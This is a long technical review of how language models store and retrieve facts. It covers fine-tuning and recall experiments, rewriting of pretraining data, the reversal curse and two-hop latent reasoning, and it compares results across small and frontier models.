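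Fine-tuning on more data did not always help. On history questions from a multiple-choice test called MMLU, a Llama model fine-tuned on the half of the examples it was most confident about scored 61.4%. It scored 58.8% with all of the examples and 55.6% with only the other half. A poor result after fine-tuning may therefore underestimate how much a web-trained model has stored and can be made to output. The use of unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning might also explain a result from the film test. The smaller Llama-2 had not trained on the articles about the other films, so the facts in them were as obscure to it as possible. Fine-tuning it on questions about those films left its score at 27.1%, slightly below where it started.

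However, the attention effect does not explain the failure in the biography experiment, where every invented person appeared equally often. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulation, the difference between famous and obscure facts also shrank as pretraining went on, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on each biography hundreds of times.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which a model can build on when it learns something new, from inert facts, which it can recall but not build on in a given task. One test teaches the model an arbitrary association with Paris, such as "crab", and checks whether the model extends it to Munich. Whether a fact was linearly readable from the model's activations before fine-tuning predicted this generalization better than whether the model could recall the fact. This fits the probe results from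 the biography experiment, where how the model stored a fact also mattered more than whether it had memorized it.

### Encoded and known facts in frontier models

All of these experiments used models far below the frontier. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A model encodes a fact if it can supply the fact when given the original passage, and knows the fact if it can answer all four questions without the passage.

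Two prompts test encoding. One stops just before the missing name or date, and the other ends with a question. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding with thinking (any text a model produces before its answer) turned off, so that the model couldn't work out the answer in writing.

The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts. The last three columns divide up the encoded facts.

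| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

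GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5.2, though newer, did slightly worse than GPT-5 at both encoding and recall.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two prompts, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model had a 92% chance of passing any single prompt, with or without the passage, and that the prompts were independent. It would encode 99% of the facts and know only 72%, almost exactly matching Gemini 3 Pro, without any special difficulty in recall. Prompts about the same fact are not independent, so this example overstates the effect of the definitions, but the raw gap is still not a reliable measure of inaccessible knowledge.

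The measure of knowing also includes the two reversed questions, which had no counterpart in the biography experiment. If only the two forward questions count, GPT-5 knew 82.9% of the facts it encoded. This is the fairest figure to compare with the 9.7% from the biography experiment.

Other results suggest that the recall problem is nonetheless real. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they didn't know directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If the gap came only from strict scoring, thinking should have helped about equally in both cases. The conclusions also hardly depended on the grade a model has to exceed to pass a prompt. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the threshold was 0.99 instead of 0.5.

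Calderon and colleagues asked each question once in words close to the Wikipedia passage and once in a more natural style, and found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 statistical comparisons. In frontier models, the extraction failure therefore seems to come less from the question's exact wording than from the absence of the surrounding passage. This resembles the biography experiment, where the model could give an employer after reading the earlier attributes but not from the name alone. Calderon and colleagues didn't test whether the two failures have the same cause.

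### Access and model size

Calderon and colleagues conclude from Gemma 3, a family of smaller Google models, that greater size mainly improves encoding and doesn't necessarily improve recall. They point out that recall failures made up a growing share of the errors as the models got larger. But larger models also encode many more facts, so they have more opportunities to fail at recall. Among the facts that each model encoded, the share it could also recall without thinking rose from about 6% with 1 billion parameters to 24% with 4 billion, 37% with 12 billion and 47% with 27 billion. The share was 65% for GPT-5 and 74% for Gemini 3 Pro.

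The smallest Gemma model does almost as badly as the biography models, which had up to 682 million parameters and failed almost completely. This makes it more plausible than the film test alone does that Llama-2 did better because of its size, or something that grows with size. The comparison is rough, because the four questions are a harder test and a small model may sometimes complete a passage by guessing from the context rather than from memory. The Gemma models may also differ in how much text they trained on. If so, the larger ones would have seen each fact more often, probably in more wordings, and the rise from 6% to 47% would reflect more than the number of parameters.

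### How thinking brings out facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined why thinking would help a model answer a question that involves no reasoning, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. They tested three models whose thinking can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model. They used 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and drew up to 100 answers per question. Every model found correct answers to more questions with thinking on, even when it had many attempts in both modes. In the clearest case, Qwen3-32B answered nearly twice as many questions correctly at least once with thinking as without it.

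Some of the benefit comes from additional computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one dataset, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model into thinking mode does not fully explain the improvement. On the first dataset, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse again, and filler never helped as much as real thinking.

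Most of the remaining benefit of thinking seems to come from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking switched off. A short list of these facts recovered most of the benefit. Recalling facts can also backfire, because the model was more likely to answer incorrectly when it had made up facts while thinking.

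Recalling related facts first is much like writing out a person's biography before answering, which the biography models could not do. Their failure rate may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model fails when it can write before it answers. In Li and Liu's terms, a model that thinks first can reach a fact it would miss in a hundred direct attempts.

Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently when they used that ability. The three larger Gemma models, which were only told to reason step by step, became more likely to get a question right at least once but less likely to get it right every time. They may have been making more guesses rather than recalling more facts.

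### Rare facts and the limits of Wikipedia

If the biography experiment applies to frontier models, the failure should be worst for facts that few texts mention. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking helped more with the rare facts, reducing the recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

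Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that rare facts are usually stored but hard to reach. In absolute numbers they are right, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only 5.5% of the rare facts. But rarity still affects storage, even if the best models now store most of what this test covers. Encoding rates were so close to 100% that they could not differ much between rare and popular facts, so the effect is clearer in the failure rates. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing, but only 2.4 times as likely to be out of reach once encoded.

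The popularity gap is in the direction expected from the biography experiment, but it can't show that varied wording causes it, because popular facts also appear more often in training data and more often as answers to questions. Page views are only a rough measure of any of these three factors.

Web-trained models of every size tested, from 1 billion parameters to the frontier models of early 2026, therefore store some facts that they cannot give when asked. The near-total failure has not appeared in these models, at least for the kinds of facts that researchers have tested in the large ones. Llama-2 answered a substantial share of questions about new articles, and GPT-5 answered forward questions about most of the Wikipedia facts it encoded.

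This does not refute the claim that facts without augmentation are nearly impossible to extract, because nobody knows whether any of the 2,150 facts lacked augmentation. Wikipedia is among the most copied texts on the web, and even an article with few visitors may exist in translations, summaries and question sets. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts they expected models to have encoded, so they could test small models too. A fact that appears once in a court filing or a local newspaper is closer to a fact about an invented person with a single biography, and their benchmark contains no comparable facts.

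## Rewriting pretraining data at scale

Varying the wording and sentence order made facts extractable in the biography experiment. The practical advice for anyone training a large model is therefore to have a language model rewrite the training text so that each fact appears in several forms. Developers now rewrite trillions of tokens of text, and their models do better on benchmarks, but it is much less clear that easier fact extraction explains the improvement.

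### Nemotron-CC

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that Nvidia built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language model with 12 billion parameters wrote 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens by rewriting pages from the archive.

Nvidia first scored every page with three quality classifiers, then sorted the pages into five levels by their highest score. The model rewrote both the worst and the best pages in the style of Wikipedia. It also turned the best pages into condensed passages, extracts of the main knowledge, lists of facts, and questions with answers. Su and colleagues wanted to remove noise from bad pages and get more distinct tokens out of good ones, because repeating a page more than about four times brings diminishing returns. They weren't trying to make facts extractable, although Allen-Zhu calls the rewriting an application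 of the augmentation he and Li had studied.

To test the dataset, Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each and varied only the web text, which made up 73% of the total. The average score on ten benchmarks was 60.1% with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, 57.0% with DCLM and 53.2% with FineWeb-Edu. The last two are web collections that were heavily filtered but not rewritten. Allen-Zhu cites these gaps of about 3 and 7 points just after noting how inefficient learning without rephrasing can be, so a reader could easily attribute the gaps to rewriting.

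Nvidia's ablations suggest that rewriting contributed only a small part of its lead. Replacing four of eight repetitions of the best pages with rewritten versions raised the model's average score from 55.8% to 56.7%, and rewriting the worst pages raised it from 52.5% to 54.0%. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 53.4% to 53.6% in the first comparison and fell from 48.2% to 47.1% in the second. A model trained on pages that the three classifiers had selected from a sample of the archive averaged 59.4%, almost as high as a model trained on the final dataset, so filtering probably explains most of the lead.

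Effects of this size are also small compared with those of ordinary tuning. Allen-Zhu trained a standard model of the same size as Nvidia's, on the same data and for the same number of tokens, but tuned the learning rate more carefully. That model scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's.

The ablation may still understate how much rewriting helped the best-scoring model. The ablation used a mixture of formats, whereas all the rewritten text in the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC consists of questions and answers, which Nvidia appended to the passages they came from. Nemotron-CC therefore resembles mixed training, which worked with only one wording per person, at least as much as it resembles augmentation. So even if Nemotron-CC makes facts easier to extract, rewording may not be the reason.

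### Mixing rewritten and original text

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text, rewritten web text, textbooks a model wrote from scratch, and mixtures of these. With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture containing one-third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on web text. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%.

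The failure of purely rewritten text isn't evidence against augmentation, because replacing a page with a single rewritten version still leaves the model with one wording of each fact. Kang and colleagues also measured loss on held-out text from many ordinary sources. A model trained only on tidy rewrites may predict such text badly because some of the words were rare in its training data, however well it has learned the facts.

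The speed-up is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The web text was unfiltered, so rewriting it also cleaned it. A model can also lower its loss by predicting grammar, style or common phrases better. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that loss is not the final goal and that their findings need checking at frontier scale. When they extrapolated to larger models trained on a fixed amount of text, rewritten data became less attractive.

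*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), from the company DatologyAI, makes much larger claims for a rewriting method called BeyondWeb. A model with 8 billion parameters needed only 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match the benchmark scores of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web collection, which is a speed-up of 7.7 times. The speed-up over Nvidia's rewritten text was 2.7 times. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in these results. BeyondWeb also starts from pages the company had selected for quality, so some of the speed-up over RedPajama comes from filtering rather than rewriting.

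A smaller experiment by DatologyAI is more informative because it holds the source pages fixed. Each model had a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Training on 10 billion tokens of good web pages twice gave an average score of 45.5%. Training on them once, along with rewritten versions of the same pages, gave 49.2%. Even 20 billion tokens of web text without repetition gave only 46.2%. Filtering can't explain the 3.7-point gain from replacing repetition with rewritten pages, which is about four times the 0.9 points that Nvidia found when it replaced repetitions of good pages. DatologyAI's models were smaller than Nvidia's, though, and trained on a fiftieth as much text.

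### Inherited knowledge and benchmark formats

If filtering can't account for all of the improvement, the rewriting model may be adding facts that the original page lacks. For example, a page might mention a battle without its date, and the model might add the date. Under this explanation, larger models should produce better training text because they have learned more facts.

Larger or more knowledgeable models mostly don't produce better pretraining data. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter rewriter than with a 3-billion one, but no further improvement at 70 billion. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that a rewriter with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion. Lee and colleagues tried eleven generator setups and found no correlation between a generator's knowledge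 of the documents' subjects and how much another model learned from its text.

This is good evidence that rewriting is not mainly a way of copying knowledge from a stronger model. Some copying is still possible, because even a small rewriter has typically trained on trillions of tokens, whereas the models in Niklaus and colleagues' main experiments trained on 21 billion, so the rewriter could contain much knowledge that its student lacks.

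The format of the rewritten text seems to matter more. Niklaus and colleagues trained models on equal parts of filtered web text and rewritten versions of it, then averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on the web text alone gave a score of 11.8. Adding Wikipedia-style paraphrases raised the score to 13.1, tables with a question and answer raised it to 14.8, and math word problems to 15.3. Most of the older rewriting prompts did no better than training on the DCLM dataset without any rewriting, which gave 13.8.

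Some of these gains have little to do with stored knowledge. With Niklaus and colleagues' best rewriter, the table format beat DCLM by 18.7 points on SQuAD, a reading test that puts the relevant passage in the prompt. That gain alone raises the average by about 1.6 points. A model can improve on SQuAD by learning to find an answer in a passage and state it briefly, without recalling any more facts from pretraining. They warn against confusing better data with data that matches the format of the benchmarks.

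DatologyAI tested a simpler version of the style explanation by increasing the share of natural conversations in the training text, from sources such as question forums and customer support pages. Scores improved modestly and soon leveled off. Conversational style is therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit, but the experiment did not test tables, lists or textbook prose.

### A corpus made entirely of synthetic text

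Of these large datasets, SYNTH comes closest to the biography experiment. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes how SYNTH's makers turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens. A model generated about 100 queries from each selected passage, varying the type of question, difficulty, language and supposed user. Another model wrote the answers, with reasoning, from the original passage and a related one. PleIAs trained its models on SYNTH in a single stage, with no fine-tuning afterwards.

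PleIAs then asked the models about 500 subjects from the source articles. Each question began "What do you know about", a wording that did not appear in a sample of 5,000 training queries. Another language model split the responses into separate claims and compared them with Wikipedia. Of the claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, it supported 79% of those from PleIAs's 600-million-parameter model and 66% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized model trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

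This measures recall without the passage, which is much closer to extractability than loss or an average of benchmarks. But Qwen's developers did not concentrate its training on these articles. SYNTH improved recall of a chosen set of facts but left the model with narrower knowledge. When PleIAs asked its largest model about Wikipedia subjects outside the source articles, it declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects inside them. The precision of the answers it did give fell from 82% to 62%. A comparable web-trained model declined only 7% of the time and kept a precision of 81%.

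PleIAs also trained a model of the same design on English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions. It scored at least 11 points below the SYNTH model on general benchmarks. The comparison holds architecture and compute fixed, but not how often the training data repeats the same content. In roughly two passes through SYNTH, the 600-million-parameter model was trained on the content of each source passage about 200 times. The Wikipedia model was trained on each article about 17 times, and its capacity was divided among far more articles.

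Outside tests are also less favorable to SYNTH. Niklaus and colleagues gave it a score of 10.0, the lowest of the four synthetic datasets they compared and well below DCLM. They trained for fewer tokens and formatted the benchmarks differently, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show how much a dataset's ranking can depend on the test.

### What a clean test would compare

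To test whether rewriting makes facts extractable, researchers would need documents that were not in either model's earlier training data. They would train one model on repeated copies of the original documents and another on rewritten versions of the same documents, keeping the number of training tokens and exposures equal. They would also need to check that the rewriter had added no facts.

A third model should be trained on the original documents plus rewritten versions of unrelated ones. Its training data would contain just as much clean prose and just as many questions, but no second wording of the tested facts. The researchers would test all three models for both memorization and extractability, as in the biography experiment. If the third model did as well as the one trained on rewritten versions of the test documents, the benefit would come from style or from a general tendency to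 store facts accessibly, like the one that training on the celebrity biographies seems to have produced.

Several studies use parts of this design. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated documents with up to 16 paraphrases of each, but mainly measures loss. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), web-trained models that saw the same statements repeatedly answered recall questions and paraphrased questions well, but longer training did not make them consistently better at applying or combining the facts. A test with only direct questions could therefore miss some of the benefit of varied training.

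Lee and colleagues used 36 documents published after OLMo 2's training data ended, and searched that data to confirm that the documents weren't in it. In one experiment, they resumed the original pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with the new documents mixed into its usual data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents rose from 34.3% to 37.2% with repeated originals, 37.5% with paraphrases, and 42.3% when blog posts, textbook passages and question-and-answer pages replaced the originals entirely.

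The new versions contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals did, so they didn't help simply by supplying the answers. Question-and-answer pages worked no better than textbooks or blog posts, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on practice with questions. The benefit grew with model size, from almost nothing at 1 billion parameters. This is encouraging for frontier models and conflicts with Kang and colleagues' extrapolation from loss. But Lee and colleagues did not fine-tune on questions about some documents and test on others, and their gain of 5 points over repetition is much smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% in the biography experiment.

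### Which biography condition resembles current training data

Even if rewriting helps for other reasons, it changes how the biography experiment applies to frontier models. Extraction failed in that experiment when facts appeared in only one form, and the more developers rewrite their data, the fewer such facts there are.

Developers have continued to rewrite pretraining data since Nemotron-CC. NVIDIA has released a second version of that dataset, which adds eight snapshots from 2024 and 2025 and uses a newer model for the rewriting. DatologyAI says the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 report using rewriting or benefiting from it, but DatologyAI sells rewritten data and so has reason to present the practice as standard. Most developers don't publish enough to show how much of their text they rewrite.

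Some researchers who plant facts in training data now treat varied text as the realistic condition. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language, including news items, advertisements and forum replies, because facts in real text appear in many contexts. The original experiment used only five biographies per person.

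For facts that appear in rewritten text, the model with five varied biographies is therefore a better guide than the model with one. It is still an imperfect guide, because a rewriter that works through a passage from beginning to end may keep the facts in the same order, and in the biography experiment new orders helped more than new wordings. Questions and answers are probably more useful here, because each question usually names its subject and covers one fact without the surrounding details.

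Rewriting also leaves out much of the web. To save time and computation, Nvidia rewrote only the best and worst pages of Common Crawl, which hold about a fifth of the original tokens, and left the pages of middling quality alone. A fact mentioned once on one of those middling pages still has a single wording in that dataset. Whether a model can extract it may depend on whether rewriting the other pages helps, as the celebrity biographies helped with the other biographies. They helped less when the two groups of biographies had different formats.

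## Reversed questions and two-step questions

In the biography experiment, presenting facts in several wordings and sentence orders made them extractable, but the small models could not find a person from that person's attributes. They also struggled to use a stored fact for anything beyond repeating it unless they wrote the fact down first. Frontier models still do somewhat worse on reversed questions, while larger models' apparent inability to combine facts depends heavily on the facts being invented.

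### Finding a person from their attributes

In *Knowledge Manipulation* (2023), a companion to the biography experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model could name a person from their attributes, for example the person born in Princeton on October 2, 1996. Every biography begins with the person's name, so the model learns to predict attributes from names. As before, the model trained on questions about half of the people and was tested on the other half.

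Accuracy was close to zero on all ten kinds of question, even the easiest, which listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Writing each biography in five wordings with shuffled sentences had raised accuracy on ordinary extraction to 96.6%, but it did not help here. Mixing the questions into pretraining did not help either, and nor did using models 5.5 times as large and biographies of 5 million people. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some of the attributes before the name first appeared.

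One version of the data repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, so Anya's birth city often came just before her name. This did not help either, probably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence without connecting it to the city. The model seems to learn the reverse direction only if it sometimes has to predict the name from the attributes alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot search their knowledge in reverse unless the training text already contains the reversed order. When they gave GPT-4 a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. But a novel's sentences come in the same order in every copy, so they resemble the invented biographies much more than most facts on the web do. GPT-4 did better with the Bible, where it could recall a verse's number, subtract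 one, and recall the verse with that number.

### The reversal curse in larger models

At about the same time, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the same failure in models already trained on the web. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the name and description in the same order. Asked for the name that matched a description, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered 96.7% correctly for facts it had learned with the description first, but almost never for facts it had learned with the name first.

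The model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training data, at every GPT-3 size tested from 350 million parameters up. Berglund and colleagues also included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. This did not help, and neither did a dataset more than ten times as large.

These experiments used a model far larger than the biography models and trained on real text, so small size and the lack of ordinary language cannot explain the failure. But GPT-3 learned the invented facts through brief fine-tuning. To test facts learned in ordinary pretraining, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded on only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct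 answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked who her son is.

The celebrity test probably exaggerates the effect of order. Far more has been written about Tom Cruise than about his mother, so the reversed question starts from a much more obscure person. The test also kept only facts that GPT-4 had already recalled in the forward direction. And GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid discussing private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

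GPT-4 easily reversed the statement when it was in the prompt, so it could recognize that the two forms mean the same thing. But it could not use that ability to retrieve information stored from training.

### Reverse questions in frontier models

Calderon and colleagues asked four questions about each Wikipedia fact, two of which reversed the order of the original passage. All but one of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts when asked in reverse, compared with 82.9% when asked forward.

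GPT-5 therefore showed the same effect as the small models, but a drop from nearly 97% to nearly zero in the small models was a gap of only 9 percentage points in GPT-5. The small gap does not show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order, because it may have learned these facts in both orders. For example, Wikipedia may put the band before the club, while a concert listing puts the club before the band. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem survives even in models trained on trillions of tokens because rare facts may appear in only one order, while common facts appear in both.

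Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions, and the disadvantage disappeared. The reverse questions were easier than the forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models associate the two parts of a fact in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

The multiple-choice result fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model that stores facts in only one direction. If the question is which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club, and the choices are Oasis and three other bands, the model can work forward from each band and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk. So the result is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but weak evidence that it has stored a link from the club to the band.

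Thinking nearly eliminated the gap. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward questions, leaving a difference of about 2 points. Thinking may work partly like multiple choice, because a model that writes down possible bands can then check each one in the forward direction. In practice, the reversal curse matters little for a model that is allowed to think, at least for facts as well known as these.

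### What training data can change

The reversal failure could occur because the model doesn't know that "father of" and "son of" are inverse relations, or because it knows this but can't start from the second name. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these causes by training small models from scratch on invented families.

The training text stated each relationship both ways for most families, but for the test families it gave only one direction, such as "A is the father of B" without "B is the son of A." Zhu and colleagues then asked, "Who is the son of A?" The correct answer, B, depends on how the two relations are connected, but A still comes before B, as it did in training. Accuracy on these questions exceeded 95% under the best training conditions, but it dropped substantially when the question started from B.

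The small models had therefore learned the relation well enough, and the order of the names caused most of the failure. The gap largely disappeared when the training data included the facts in both orders. A diffusion language model, which does not have to produce text from left to right, did not show the failure.

Models learned the inverse relation reliably only from varied text. Given a new father and son in the prompt, a model trained on 10,000 families completed the inverse statement 13.5% of the time if the training text used one set of wordings per family, and 95% of the time if it used ten. Web text describes family relationships in far more than ten ways, so a large model has probably learned the relation, though it may still not have learned the reverse order for a particular pair of people.

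A model trained on both orders of a fact may not learn a single fact that it can use in either direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined training methods that hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods improved performance on reversed questions only if the model had to predict, during training, the name that the question would later ask for. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries.

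However, a recent result contradicts the claim that a model needs the reversed fact itself. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". The added sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but a pretrained one-billion-parameter model then answered 50% of the reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

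Ma and colleagues explain this with a transformer that has one layer and divides its attention equally between a name and a relation. The scores it gives to the possible answers are

scores = ½ W(z_s + z_r)

where z_s is a vector for the name, z_r is a vector for the relation, and W is a matrix of learned weights. Training on forward facts alone strengthens the weights from Alice to Bob, but it leaves the weights from Bob to all the possible wives equal, so the model can only guess. The added sentences also require weights from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Gradient descent favors a simple matrix that fits all the data, and the simplest one that fits these three links also strengthens the link from Bob to Alice.

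The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the model must already represent the two relations as inverses. A web-trained model may come close to this, but nothing would push a model trained only on one-directional biographies toward it. Ma and colleagues' examples also include "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which gives the model practice with the reversed relation, though it doesn't mention Bob. Even so, the 50% result shows that predicting text from left to right does not make the failure unavoidable.

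### Comparing and classifying stored facts

The difficulty with reversed questions is retrieving the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether a model can use a fact it retrieves easily. They took models pretrained on five varied biographies per person. When asked, these models could give almost every birth date and 98% of majors. They then fine-tuned the models on questions such as whether Anya was born in an even month, or whether her major ranked above someone else's on an invented scale of "luckiness".

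The table shows the results on held-out people after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 others. In the last column, the model wrote down the relevant months or majors before answering.

| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two majors ranks higher? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
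| How far apart do two majors rank? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The 95.3% on even months is less impressive than it looks because there are only 12 months to learn. With questions about 10,000 people, the model got only 75.9% right. Accuracy on comparing majors stayed near chance in a larger model fine-tuned on more than 2.5 million examples. Practice at writing the facts down did little to help the model answer directly.

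GPT-4 seemed to have the same difficulty. It correctly gave 99% of the relevant birth dates of people with Wikipedia biographies. But when asked directly which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for people born between 1900 and 1910. Approximate birth dates would produce about this pattern, since they would help in comparing people born decades apart but not people born in the same decade. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that larger models would not easily overcome the problem.

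Larger models have since overcome at least part of this difficulty. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to recall two numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, and give only their sum. It answered the uranium and Euler question correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, it scored 85.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times.

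Adding familiar numbers is easier than using a ranking of majors that exists only in the fine-tuning data. The biography models had never been trained on ordinary text, so they had to learn even that October is an even month from fine-tuning. To answer directly, they had to combine that fact with a fact about Anya from pretraining. Their failure may therefore reflect difficulty combining newly learned facts more than difficulty using knowledge in general.

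### Two new facts, or one new and one old

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested that difference in web-trained models. A two-step question asks for a fact about something it does not name. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it answers without writing down any intermediate step, and has not memorized the answer, it has used latent reasoning, which takes place inside the model before it answers.

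In the fully synthetic condition, both facts were invented. For example, a model learned from separate examples that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then had to answer where Russ's spouse was born. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of linked facts, with 30 paraphrases of each question. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, as examples of the task.

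On the other 243 chains, the models could recall each fact separately. They usually named the right city if they could write "Hay" first, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct city no more probability than a city taken from another question.

In the semi-synthetic condition, only the fact about the person was invented. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. It had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Asked directly who created Nadia's favorite language, it sometimes answered "Martin Odersky". Across 17 datasets of this kind, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly.

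The 20% understates how often the model combined facts it knew, because it could answer only about 65% of the ordinary questions about things like Scala. If it succeeded only when it knew both facts, its success rate in those cases was about 30%. That is still far from reliable, but when the model succeeded it must have combined the two facts, because Nadia doesn't exist and no web page could have connected her with Odersky.

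Balesni and colleagues warn against generalizing too quickly from either kind of result. The fully synthetic experiment alone would suggest that language models cannot combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate step, but the semi-synthetic experiment shows that they can. They checked that differences in learning rate, training length and paraphrasing did not explain the contrast. They also caution that success on real facts may come from memory rather than reasoning.

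### How invented facts can produce a false failure

A synthetic experiment makes a model appear to lack an ability it has if the model cannot apply that ability to facts learned in the way the experiment taught them. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this happened with Russ and Hay. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce the word "Hay". From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to the word "Hay" in its input. The two-step question does not contain that word, so the model has only an internal representation of Hay, in a form suited to producing the name. It may not be able to retrieve Hay's birthplace from that form.

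Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned all the facts individually, but only some of them also appeared in two-step training questions. It could answer new two-step questions if the fact needed for the second step had appeared in those training questions. If it had learned that fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance. The fact needed for the first step could be one the model had learned only on its own.

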